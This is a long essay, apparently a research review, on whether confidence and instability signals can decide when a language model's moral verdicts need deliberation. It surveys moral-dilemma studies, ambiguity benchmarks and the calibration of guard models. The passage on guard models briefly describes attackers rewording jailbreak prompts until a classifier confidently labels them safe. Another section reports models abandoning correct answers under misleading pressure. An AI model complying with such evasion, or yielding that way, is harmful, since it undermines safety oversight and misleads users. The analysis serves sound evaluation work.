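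Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false regardless of what people think. On this view, even a unanimous public can be wrong. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery. A model trained on their opinions might have been 95% confident that slavery was permissible, and if 95% of people agreed, it would have been perfectly calibrated against the answer of a randomly chosen person. A confidence gate would not have triggered deliberation. In the 70–30 example, if the majority is mistaken on 40 of the 100 questions, the model is right on 60 and its 70% confidence is 10 points too high.

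Someone might reply that agreement is at least evidence of truth. How strong this evidence is depends on people's reliability and independence. Suppose that both answers start out equally likely to be right, that each person independently has a chance r of choosing the right one, and that ten people split 7 to 3. Then

probability that the majority is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − r) ÷ r)⁴)

The exponent is the majority's lead, 7 − 3 = 4. The majority has an 84% chance of being right if each person is right 60% of the time, but only a 16% chance if each person is right 40% of the time, for example because they share a prejudice. If 100 people split 70 to 30, the exponent is 40, and the majority is almost certainly right if each person is right 60% of the time.

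So 70% agreement rarely means a 70% chance of being right. People who grew up with the same assumptions do not judge independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Moral questions also have no answer key from which to estimate r.

Even if the realist reply is right, human disagreement is still useful to a gate because it predicts whether the user will meet people who think differently, which is a reason to present more than one side. But it can't measure moral error. A realist can still look for mistakes that almost any moral view would recognize, such as a verdict that rests on a false factual claim, or different verdicts on two cases that differ only in people's names. A signal that predicts these mistakes tracks some moral error, though it would miss a mistaken principle that the model applies consistently.

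### Controversy is different from certainty

Even as a description of opinion, a split leaves out how sure people are. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured controversy and certainty separately. They used 135 dilemmas and 54,827 verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Controversy was the share of verdicts on the minority side. Group certainty was the share of comments on each side that sounded certain. A language model rated the comments for certainty, and the researchers checked its ratings against experts.

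When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority was usually more certain than the minority. Near an even split, either side could be more certain. A 50–50 split can therefore mean two confident camps or many people who are mostly unsure, and a model's 50% confidence could reflect either. Deliberation seems more promising when people are unsure, because they may not have found the decisive consideration. Two confident camps probably know the main arguments already, so an answer that explains both positions may be more useful than deliberation. This is a guess, since the study didn't involve models that deliberate.

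Chen and colleagues then tested how such information affects people. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Before answering again, they saw how the forum's users had split, how certain each side was, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants changed their verdict or became less confident.

| Information shown | Judgments that weakened |
|---|---|
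| None | 5.3% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

Among participants who saw only the controversy, 27.3% of judgments weakened when the participant was in the minority and 7.9% when they were in the majority. None of the displays contained an argument. A second verdict can therefore differ from the first without any new moral reasons, which is a problem for using revised verdicts as the standard of correctness.

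When participants saw both kinds of information, certainty on their own side was still clearly associated with less weakening, but certainty on the other side was not. Chen and colleagues note that the confidence of like-minded people may help a well-founded minority view survive but may also protect a mistaken one. They found no evidence on whether the revised judgments were better, and they warn against treating either popularity or certainty as a sign of moral correctness.

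### Do uncertainty signals work when several answers are right?

Some factual questions also have more than one acceptable answer, and researchers can use them to test uncertainty signals without settling any moral dispute. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define a model's epistemic error as the gap between its distribution over answers and the true one:

gap = Σ (true probability) × log₂(true probability ÷ model's probability)

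Suppose a model assigns 70% to one answer and 30% to another. If the true distribution is also 70–30, the gap between the two distributions is zero. If the less likely answer is the only right one, the gap is log₂(1 ÷ 0.3), or 1.74 bits. The model's output is the same either way, so no calculation from that output alone can distinguish the cases. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers. They also show that the models in an ensemble can disagree strongly even when the gap is zero, for example when each model assigns 100% to a different answer and their average matches the true distribution.

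They then tested six versions of three open models on two sets of ambiguous questions, with 468 and 2,553 items. They estimated the true distribution by counting how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the distribution is 67–33. The table shows how well three signals ranked questions by the size of the gap, on a scale like AUROC where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the six versions, and TriviaQA is the comparison set, with one right answer per question.

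| Signal | TriviaQA | Revised MAQA (468) | Revised AmbigQA (2,553) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The proof is convincing, but the experiment judges a model by how closely its answers match Wikipedia's frequencies, which is a strange standard of correctness. "Elsa" and "Anna" are both correct answers, even if Wikipedia mentions Elsa twice as often. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet it has a large gap by this measure because its answers are far from those frequencies. The near-chance scores show that the signals don't track this gap, but they don't show that the signals fail to find wrong answers. The standard would be even worse for moral questions, because it would reward a model for repeating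 each view as often as its training text does.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this problem by accepting any valid answer as right. They tested five models and six uncertainty measures. They first trained a classifier to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous, and then used its estimate to combine two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. Their main score shows how much a signal improves accuracy as a system discards its least trusted answers, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. These are results for Qwen3-14B:

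| Signal | AmbigQA, alone | AmbigQA, with ambiguity estimate | TriviaQA, alone | TriviaQA, with ambiguity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| All six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.795 |

One question was how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising) are acceptable answers. Semantic entropy alone implied a 74% chance of error because the model's answers varied. Accounting for the ambiguity reduced this estimate to almost zero. A gate that used the adjusted estimate would not have triggered needless deliberation.

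It is less clear that knowing about ambiguity caused the improvement. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also replaced the classifier's estimates with yes/no ambiguity labels, from human annotators for AmbigQA and from a language model for TriviaQA. With these labels, semantic entropy scored only 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. They suggest that graded estimates carry more information than yes/no labels. But the classifier is built from uncertainty measures, so it may be supplying extra information about errors instead. It was also weak at detecting ambiguity, with an AUROC of at most 0.73. For the Pac-Man question, it estimated a 53% chance of ambiguity, compared with 44% for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

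Their third dataset consists of yes/no questions, some with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Both answers count as right on the conflicting questions, so every model scored 100% on them. The score for semantic entropy rose from 0.086 to 0.968 with the true labels, because any answer to a question labeled as conflicting was certain to count as right. If a moral benchmark accepted both answers wherever people disagree, a gate could look excellent simply by never triggering deliberation on controversial questions.

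### Three reasons for a split answer

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot whether to accept an expensive watch from a pupil's parents. Seven of ten sampled replies advise declining it, and three advise accepting. The replies may be split for at least three reasons, which call for different responses.

| Reason | In the example | Can deliberation resolve it? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts are missing | The teacher hasn't said whether the pupil is still in the class | No, but it may reveal which fact is missing | Ask the user |
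| People disagree | The pupil has left and no rule forbids gifts, but some people still find accepting improper | No, but it can work out the case for each side | Present both sides |
| The model hasn't learned or applied the norm | The teacher is about to grade the pupil, and nearly everyone would say to decline | Yes, if the model knows the norm but the fast answer missed it | Deliberate, or look up the professional rules |

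A model's replies may agree even when the question leaves out a necessary fact. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that lacked a detail needed to answer it. When the detail was missing, the three models they tested overwhelmingly chose an interpretation and answered instead of asking for clarification. If a model assumes every time that the pupil has left the class, all ten replies may agree, and a gate that relies on semantic entropy will accept the answer. Stated confidence was comparatively good at detecting the incomplete questions, especially in the larger models, but it helped little when several answers were right.

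Another way to find missing facts is to generate possible clarifications of the question. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) compute semantic entropy over these clarifications without answering them. Across three benchmarks, this detected ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that also generates answers. Both scores are low, but the clarification method used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

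Leaving out the answers has a drawback for moral advice. Almost every description of a dilemma omits many details, and a detail is worth asking about only if it would change the advice. For example, it matters whether the teacher will grade the pupil, but probably not which subject they teach. To tell which details matter, a system has to compare its advice under each possibility.

To detect disagreement among people, a system can ask the model to estimate what share of them would choose each answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this direct estimate with asking the model ten times which label people would most likely give and using the share of its answers that went to each label as the estimate. Their data covered hate speech, emotions in text and preferences between chatbot replies. On the items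 that divided people most, the direct estimate was closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons.

Writing out a chain of thought improved ordinary chat models' estimates in 70% of comparisons on these divisive items. However, models trained to reason through reinforcement learning on checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, and forcing them to reason for longer brought no significant gain. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on tasks with one right answer makes models overlook legitimate disagreement. If so, a reasoning model might give a single verdict on a contested question when the user needs to see both sides.

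These methods suggest an order of checks for when a model's replies are split. The system could first vary the missing facts and ask the user about any that change the advice. If the replies remain split, it could estimate how much people would disagree and present both sides when the disagreement is large. It would deliberate when its replies are split but people would mostly agree, since that pattern suggests the fast answer missed a norm. None of these studies tested such a sequence, and a model that never learned a norm may also fail to predict that people agree on it.

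## How do confidence signals behave on moral dilemmas?

A model could be less confident about moral dilemmas than about questions with obvious answers. But a confidence gate can select which dilemmas get deliberate reasoning only if the model is also less confident about the ones it handles badly. Researchers have mostly tested whether models recognize dilemmas, perhaps because that doesn't require deciding which answer to a dilemma is wrong.

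### Are models less sure about dilemmas?

The best-known early test is MoralChoice, a survey that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave to 28 language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Every question offers two actions. In the 687 clear questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, one action is plainly better, as a majority of three annotators confirmed. In the 680 ambiguous questions, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life, there are objections to both actions.

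A model's answer can depend on how a question presents its options, so Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the actions. They sampled ten answers per form for the ambiguous questions and five for the clear ones. This let them separate uncertainty within one form from inconsistency between forms:

entropy over all forms = average entropy within a form + inconsistency between forms

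This is the formula for ensembles with question forms in place of models. Suppose the question is whether to break a promise to a friend, and compare two models that both favor breaking it 66% of the time on average:

| | All six forms at 66% | Four forms at 98%, two at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over all forms | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Average entropy within a form | 0.92 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Inconsistency between forms | 0 bits | 0.78 bits |

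A gate that uses only one form of the question would detect the first model's uncertainty but miss the second's. For the second model, it would measure 98% confidence and accept whichever verdict that form produced. Like the second model, some of the smallest OpenAI models in the survey changed their choice depending on the order of the options or the template, even on clear questions.

Most models gave the commonsense action a high probability on the clear questions, and most were uncertain on the ambiguous ones. The seven exceptions, which included GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, had an average entropy of about 0.7 bits on the ambiguous questions, equivalent to an 80–20 split. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models also tended to prefer the same actions, and all four favored refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these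 models firm views that carried over to ambiguous cases.

Two features of the survey complicate the main result. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50% probability for each action, so a refusal looks the same as uncertainty. Also, GPT-4 drafted the clear questions, while an older model expanded the ambiguous set from 100 handwritten examples, so models may have responded partly to differences in style or topic.

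*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* gave 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas to 22 models and found that most developers' newer models were more decisive, leaning more strongly toward the action that follows the moral rule. It also surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas and sorted both the people's and each model's answers to each dilemma into three categories: leaning toward keeping the rule, leaning toward breaking it, or close to evenly split. GPT-4o mini fell into the same category as the people on 65% of the dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on 50%.

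More decisive models did not give more stable answers. The researchers added context to the dilemmas by spelling out the consequences, describing someone's suffering vividly or replacing strangers with family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and those that had followed rules most strictly shifted about as much as the others. These shifts need not be mistakes, since such context can matter morally and also changed people's answers. But they show that a model's strong preference in the original dilemma is not a sign that it will keep that preference when the details change.

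Stated confidence may vary even less. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 answers to trolley-type problems, each with a confidence rating. In one group of prompts, every rating was 8 or 9 out of 10. A confidence gate could barely distinguish between these answers, although this is a small sample from one small model.

### Confidence in trolley problems

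Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested 32 open models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas about a self-driving car. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine dimensions, such as age or the number of lives at stake. They made each model begin its answer with "Case" and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. If p is the probability of the preferred case, their confidence score is

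confidence = (2p − 1)²

A 90% preference therefore scores 0.64, and a 70% preference scores 0.16.

Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions of the dilemmas. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, while Llama models tended to be unsure about nearly everything. One threshold for both families would make Llama deliberate on most dilemmas and Gemma on very few. A separate threshold for each model would not fully solve the problem, because most models were about equally confident about whether to save more lives and whether the car should swerve or stay on course. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are much less sure about swerving.

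Kwon and colleagues then used dropout to add randomness to the models' attention mechanism while the models answered. For each model, they estimated the average effect of each of the nine dimensions on whom it spares, and measured the distance between these nine averages and those of people. With a dropout rate of 10%, the averages moved closer to people's for 24 models, moved further away for seven and did not change for one. The distance for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

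They attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but their entropy figures do not support this explanation well. Dropout barely changed the average entropy of the answers to individual scenarios, so the models were, on average, about as sure of each choice as before. The total entropy rose, and the mutual information rose with it. Mutual information here measures how much the choice depends on the scenario, whereas in an ensemble it measures how much a prediction depends on which model made it.

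Two models can be equally confident in every answer and still differ in mutual information. Both might always be 90% sure, with one preferring Case 1 in every scenario and the other preferring Case 1 in half of them and Case 2 in the rest. The entropy of each answer is then 0.47 bits for both models, but the mutual information is zero for the first and 0.53 bits for the second. Dropout may therefore have weakened a tendency to choose the same case number. That could bring a model's average preferences closer to people's without making its confidence a better guide to any particular dilemma.

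Random answers can also bring a model's choices closer to people's. Suppose that being young raises a character's chance of being spared by 30 percentage points in people's choices and by 80 points in a model's. If half of the model's answers become random, the effect of youth falls to 40 points, much closer to the human figure, even though the model has learned nothing about which cases are hard. But randomness can't explain every change. Qwen3-8B tended to save fewer people without dropout and more people with it.

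One small check did compare individual answers. Three annotators judged 100 cases, and the researchers compared their average choices with those of Qwen3-1.7B, the model whose distance had fallen most. Dropout reduced the mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263. If the choices were coded as 0 and 1, always answering "50%" would have given an error of at most 0.25, so the model probably did worse than that even with dropout.

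### Can a model learn where people hesitate?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* asked models and people to choose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people went against the majority in 17.3% of their responses. For the eight models compared, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the models, the majority seems to mean each model's own most frequent choice, because some models consistently opposed the human majority when the patients differed only in number of dependents.

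This comparison sets many people against repeated runs of one model, so the 17.3% measures how much people disagreed, not how unsure any individual was. A second experiment measured hesitation more directly by adding the option to flip a coin. People used it in nearly all scenarios, but models rarely did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney", or as a request for more information, made little difference for most models.

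When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models made the same choice. When the attributes conflicted, most models often preferred the patient whom most people rejected, and their answers hardly varied across repeated samples. A gate based on that consistency would have accepted these choices without deliberation.

The researchers also tried to teach four open models to hesitate. They fine-tuned the models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, including decisions to flip a coin, and tested them on other decisions by the same people. None of the models chose the coin before training. They chose it often afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

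Some of these misses were unavoidable because the models saw a description of the patients but not of the person deciding, and people differ in when they choose to flip a coin. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 65.8% of the decisions correctly. A small neural network and a decision tree trained only on the same data scored 66.6% and 64.4%, so a language model may have had little room to do better with this information. Still, fine-tuning made the models express indecision more often without reliably making them do so in the right cases, as a confidence gate would require.

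In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained models on how people's votes were divided in two datasets from the Scruples project. In "Dilemmas", people chose the less ethical of two actions, and in "Anecdotes", they judged whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong. The researchers compared each model's token probabilities with these human judgments. In one dilemma, 80% of people thought being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting you was less ethical than posting amateur recordings on a piano forum, but Mistral-7B assigned a 95% probability to the opposite answer.

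The table shows the cross-entropy before and after fine-tuning, where lower is better. The last row is the score of a model that gives each answer 50% regardless of how people voted, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Model | Dilemmas | Anecdotes |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.732 → 0.699 | 0.697 → 0.650 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.670 → 0.665 |
| Llama 8B | 0.743 → 0.684 | 0.853 → 0.601 |
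| Always 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

On Dilemmas, all three models initially did worse than always predicting 50%, and two were still slightly worse after training. A second measure of fit to the votes improved more, by 5% to 32%. But much of the cross-entropy gain on Dilemmas may have come from making extreme probabilities less extreme, which temperature scaling could also do. The Anecdotes results are better evidence that the models learned something about individual cases, especially for Llama. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, gave about 90% to one answer whatever the dilemma.

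### Does confidence make a moral answer harder to change?

If confidence reflects how well a model can support its answer, confident answers should resist pressure that adds no argument. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from the ETHICS benchmark, all with two options. After recording a first answer, they asked again with a note claiming that experts or a majority of respondents favored one option. That option was either the benchmark answer (a helpful note) or the other one (a misleading note).

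For seven of the models, they could group the answers that were right at first by the probability of the chosen option. That probability can be below 50% even with two options, because other tokens also receive some. The table shows how often a strongly worded misleading note changed these right answers:

| Initial confidence | Factual answers changed | Moral answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 57.7% | 19.6% |
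| 50–70% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 70–90% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 90% | 19.3% | 41.2% |

On factual questions, models resisted pressure to change their answers more when they were more confident, but on moral questions they changed their least confident answers least often. Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory, and when they compared models, the difference between moral and factual answers at high confidence was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The analysis also omits GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which gave up only 13% and 10% of their correct moral answers under misleading pressure.

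The paper's main claim is that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. Across all nine models, helpful notes corrected 40.2% of wrong factual answers, while misleading notes made 31.8% of right ones wrong. On moral questions the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%.

But the models' initial accuracy on the moral questions was only 50.3%, which is what guessing would produce. If chance determines which answers are right, pressure will affect right and wrong answers equally. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of which happen to match the benchmark, and it switches 37% of the time when a note disagrees with its answer. Misleading notes will then spoil 37% of the right answers, and helpful notes will correct 37% of the wrong ones. The equal rates follow from the accuracy alone, so they are not separate evidence of a moral failing.

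The low accuracy is suspicious, because the ETHICS questions are meant to have fairly clear answers and even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer, about two thirds of the moral set. Their counts imply an accuracy of only 51% on these questions, compared with 78% on the corresponding factual questions. If the models agreed because the answers were obvious, they should have matched the benchmark far more often. Labels that did not fit the questions could produce this pattern, as could models mostly choosing the same letter, since each letter was right half the time.

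The accuracy problem also affects the comparison between 41% and 19%. When the model is confident and right on a factual question, it usually knows the answer, whereas its confident and "right" moral answers in this data are closer to a random pick from all its confident answers. The gap is much smaller if right and wrong first answers are counted together, with strong pressure against the model's answer changing about 34% of factual answers and 37% of moral ones.

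The flat pattern within the moral column remains, because measuring how often answers changed at each level of confidence does not require correct labels. It suggests that a high token probability is poor evidence of a settled moral view, at least for these models and this format. But if the models were choosing by letter, their confidence was about the letter, and the result might not apply to a moral question a user asks in ordinary words.

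Asking the models for one or two sentences of reasoning before the second answer raised both rates on moral questions to about 51%, without making the models more selective. In a sample of 250 moral answers that had changed from right to wrong, about 82% included reasoning that incorporated the pressure, for example by arguing that a practice is acceptable because it is common.

### Is instability across wordings a better signal?

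A gate could test an answer by rewording the question and checking whether the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how often verdicts change. The study used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model edited each post while keeping the conflict the same, and four models then decided who was at fault.

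| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Short persuasive additions, such as "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.8% |
| Retelling in a neutral first person or in the third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

The researchers describe the effect of surface edits as within the models' ordinary randomness, because 8.3% of posts received differing verdicts when a model judged the same text three times. That figure isn't quite comparable to the rate at which surface edits change verdicts, since three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new verdict has to differ from the usual one. On the same basis, ordinary randomness would probably change between 3% and 6% of verdicts, so surface edits seem to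 change a few verdicts that repeated sampling would not.

The instruction figures in the last three rows come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict. That gives more weight to the verdicts that nobody or everybody was at fault, which were unusually fragile, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts. The 55% also depends on a classifier that inferred verdicts from free-form advice, and two human annotators agreed on such verdicts only 66% of the time. Even so, models judged the narrator solely at fault in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in only 9% when they received the post alone. A verdict that a gate extracts with a multiple-choice prompt may therefore differ from the advice the user would receive.

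Small changes in wording can also change the models' verdicts. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. He originally ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, but in the edited version he ended by saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models had blamed nobody at first, and three changed to blaming him after the edit.

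Unrelated text can also change the probability a model assigns to an action. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a bad smell, before MoralChoice questions. On the ambiguous questions, the probability of an action changed by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On the clear ones, unpleasant descriptions lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average probability for the moral action by almost 30 points.

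Unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so the rest of the 30-point drop must have come from adding irrelevant text of any kind, rather than from the emotional bias that Shaw and colleagues infer. Three of the four models were also small, and the effects were weaker for GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

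Some inconsistency remains even when the prompt specifies an ethical theory. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) told models to judge scenarios by one ethical stance, made small changes to the scenarios, and turned the answers into logical statements. The models, including versions of GPT, Mistral and Llama, often contradicted their earlier judgments, which disagreement between ethical theories can't fully explain.

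A gate that only resamples the original question can miss verdicts that would change if the question were reworded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts on each of 200 posts, calculated the entropy from 14 of them, and used the remaining one as the reference for counting changes under rewording. The correlation between entropy and changes ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. (Their abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures avoid using the same verdict in both measurements.) The predicted rate of change was still 15% to 25% where entropy was about 5% of its maximum, and rose to 35% to 55% where entropy was 40% of its maximum.

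So repeated samples predict instability to some extent, but they miss many answers that depend on the wording. This matters most for decisive models. GPT-4.1's average entropy was only about 4% of the maximum, so a gate based on entropy would have little variation to detect, yet retelling the post changed 17% of the model's verdicts. In 38% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under all the surface edits but changed when the point of view did, so a gate that relied on trivial paraphrases would miss these cases.

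A simple version of such a gate would rewrite the user's message in the third person, get a second fast answer, and trigger deliberation if the two verdicts differ. It would trigger deliberation in about 27% of cases in this dataset, since that is how often third-person retellings changed the verdict. This requires one rewriting step and one extra answer per question, which usually takes less compute than sampling ten answers to measure semantic entropy.

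Like repeated sampling, this method misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. For example, MoralChoice includes clear questions about dealing yourself better cards from the bottom of the deck and taking a secret shortcut in a marathon. On each, at least seven of the 28 models gave cheating a probability of 75% or more, averaged over all six question forms. Some rewordings also change information that could reasonably matter. If a narrator insists on having done nothing wrong, that may be evidence of how the conversation went.

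Checking whether a verdict changes when the dilemma is reworded is therefore a promising addition to a single probability, especially for models that sound certain about everything. Such a change is stronger evidence than the probability that theverdict is arbitrary, since morally irrelevant changes in wording shouldn't affect it. But these experiments did not test whether unstable verdicts are worse by any independent standard, or whether deliberation improves them.

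### Recognizing dilemmas and ranking them

The evidence supports the claim that many models are sensitive to obvious ambiguity, but not that their confidence is calibrated on individual hard cases. If a model were 95% confident on every clear question in MoralChoice and 75% confident on every ambiguous one, a gate with an 85% threshold would separate the two sets perfectly. But it would send all 680 ambiguous questions to deliberation without indicating which ones need it most. If a newer model were 95% confident on both sets, the same gate would send no questions to deliberation.

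The kidney experiment comes closest to testing individual cases, because it compared the models' hesitation with people's decisions one at a time. The match was poor, even after training. A fairer test would need many people to judge each dilemma, so that one person's habits do not determine whether it counts as hard. It would also have to compare dilemmas of the same kind, such as different cases of assisted dying, because a model's confidence may be lower on controversial topics without being lower on the harder cases within them.

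## How do confidence signals behave in safety classification and content moderation?

Many companies use language models to judge whether a post breaks a platform's rules or whether a chatbot should refuse a request. These judgments often have a moral side, but they are easier to test than moral dilemmas because a written policy defines what counts as a violation. Reviewers label thousands of examples according to the policy. Researchers can then compare a model's answers with those labels and check whether it was less confident when it was wrong.

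Content moderation labels are a weaker answer key than the answers to trivia questions. Suppose a policy bans posts that promote illegal drugs, and someone jokes about smoking cannabis in a country where it is legal. The policy may not cover this case, and two careful reviewers may label it differently. Even a label that everyone accepts shows only what the policy requires, not whether the policy is good.

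### How well calibrated are guard models?

A guard model classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A typical guard model assigns a probability p to the word "unsafe", and its confidence in its verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p. A 3% probability of "unsafe" therefore means 97% confidence in "safe".

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The models were generally overconfident, and their calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety rules. Temperature scaling helped in some cases, but no correction worked everywhere. Poor calibration on jailbreaks is a particular problem for a gate that skips deliberation when confidence is high, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the guard model labels it safe with high confidence.

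Newer guards classify better, but many are still poorly calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues compared 12 existing guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026). The table shows six of the 13. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, and higher is better. For expected calibration error (ECE) and log loss, lower is better.

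| Guard | Average F1 | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.2 | 0.126 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of all 13 at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but its ECE was more than 1.5 times LLaDA-Guard's. Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but a far higher log loss, which penalizes confident errors severely. Its log loss was worse than the 0.69 a guard would get by always giving a probability of 50%. A fairly small number of wrong verdicts at nearly 100% confidence could explain this.

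Lek and colleagues also measured confident errors directly, as the share of examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. They published the rates only in a chart, without numerical values. The chart shows that the strongest conventional classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, made more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard.

Calibration differs widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 0.03 on one set of prompts and 0.24 on another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". A threshold tuned on the first set would be badly wrong for the second. The second set was also easier than real traffic in one respect, because Lek and colleagues kept only the prompts that annotators had marked as harmless and dropped the controversial ones, for which a gate would be most useful.

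Some confident errors seem to come from shortcuts, such as judging a response by its prompt. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses, paired each with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The rate hardly changed for two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and responses.

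LLaDA-Guard is meant to avoid shortcuts by accounting for the whole text. It hides some of the words and tries to restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score is the log probability of the text under "unsafe" minus its log probability under "safe". The formula given earlier for probes turns this score into a probability of "unsafe", so a score of 2 gives 88%. By default, the method takes six runs of the model per verdict, while an ordinary guard needs one. The method plausibly improves calibration, but Lek and colleagues didn't report the calibration of an ordinary guard trained on the same data, so some of the advantage might come from the data.

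### Overconfidence can be easy to fix

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose models as moderators on seven benchmarks, including the ETHICS questions, and found them all overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing any verdict or the order of the confidence scores. Withholding the least confident verdicts lowered the error rate among the rest for every model, but how much depended on how well the model's confidence scores ranked errors below correct verdicts.

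Hu also found that models with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. One model flagged 85% of the harmless content, and another missed 54% of the harmful content. This matters for a gate because the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Suppose that missing a threat is 20 times as bad as an escalation, and wrongly removing a post is four times as bad. The formula for the best threshold then requires at least 95% confidence to accept a "safe" verdict, but only 75% to accept an "unsafe" one. A single threshold of 85% would miss too many threats and spend too much effort checking for wrongful removals.

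### Training a second model to predict mistakes

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a gate that sends doubtful moderation decisions to human reviewers. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a company that moderates content for advertisers, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

A language model first reads a post or watches a video and answers with one of four codes:

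- 0: the content does not violate the policy
- 1: it does
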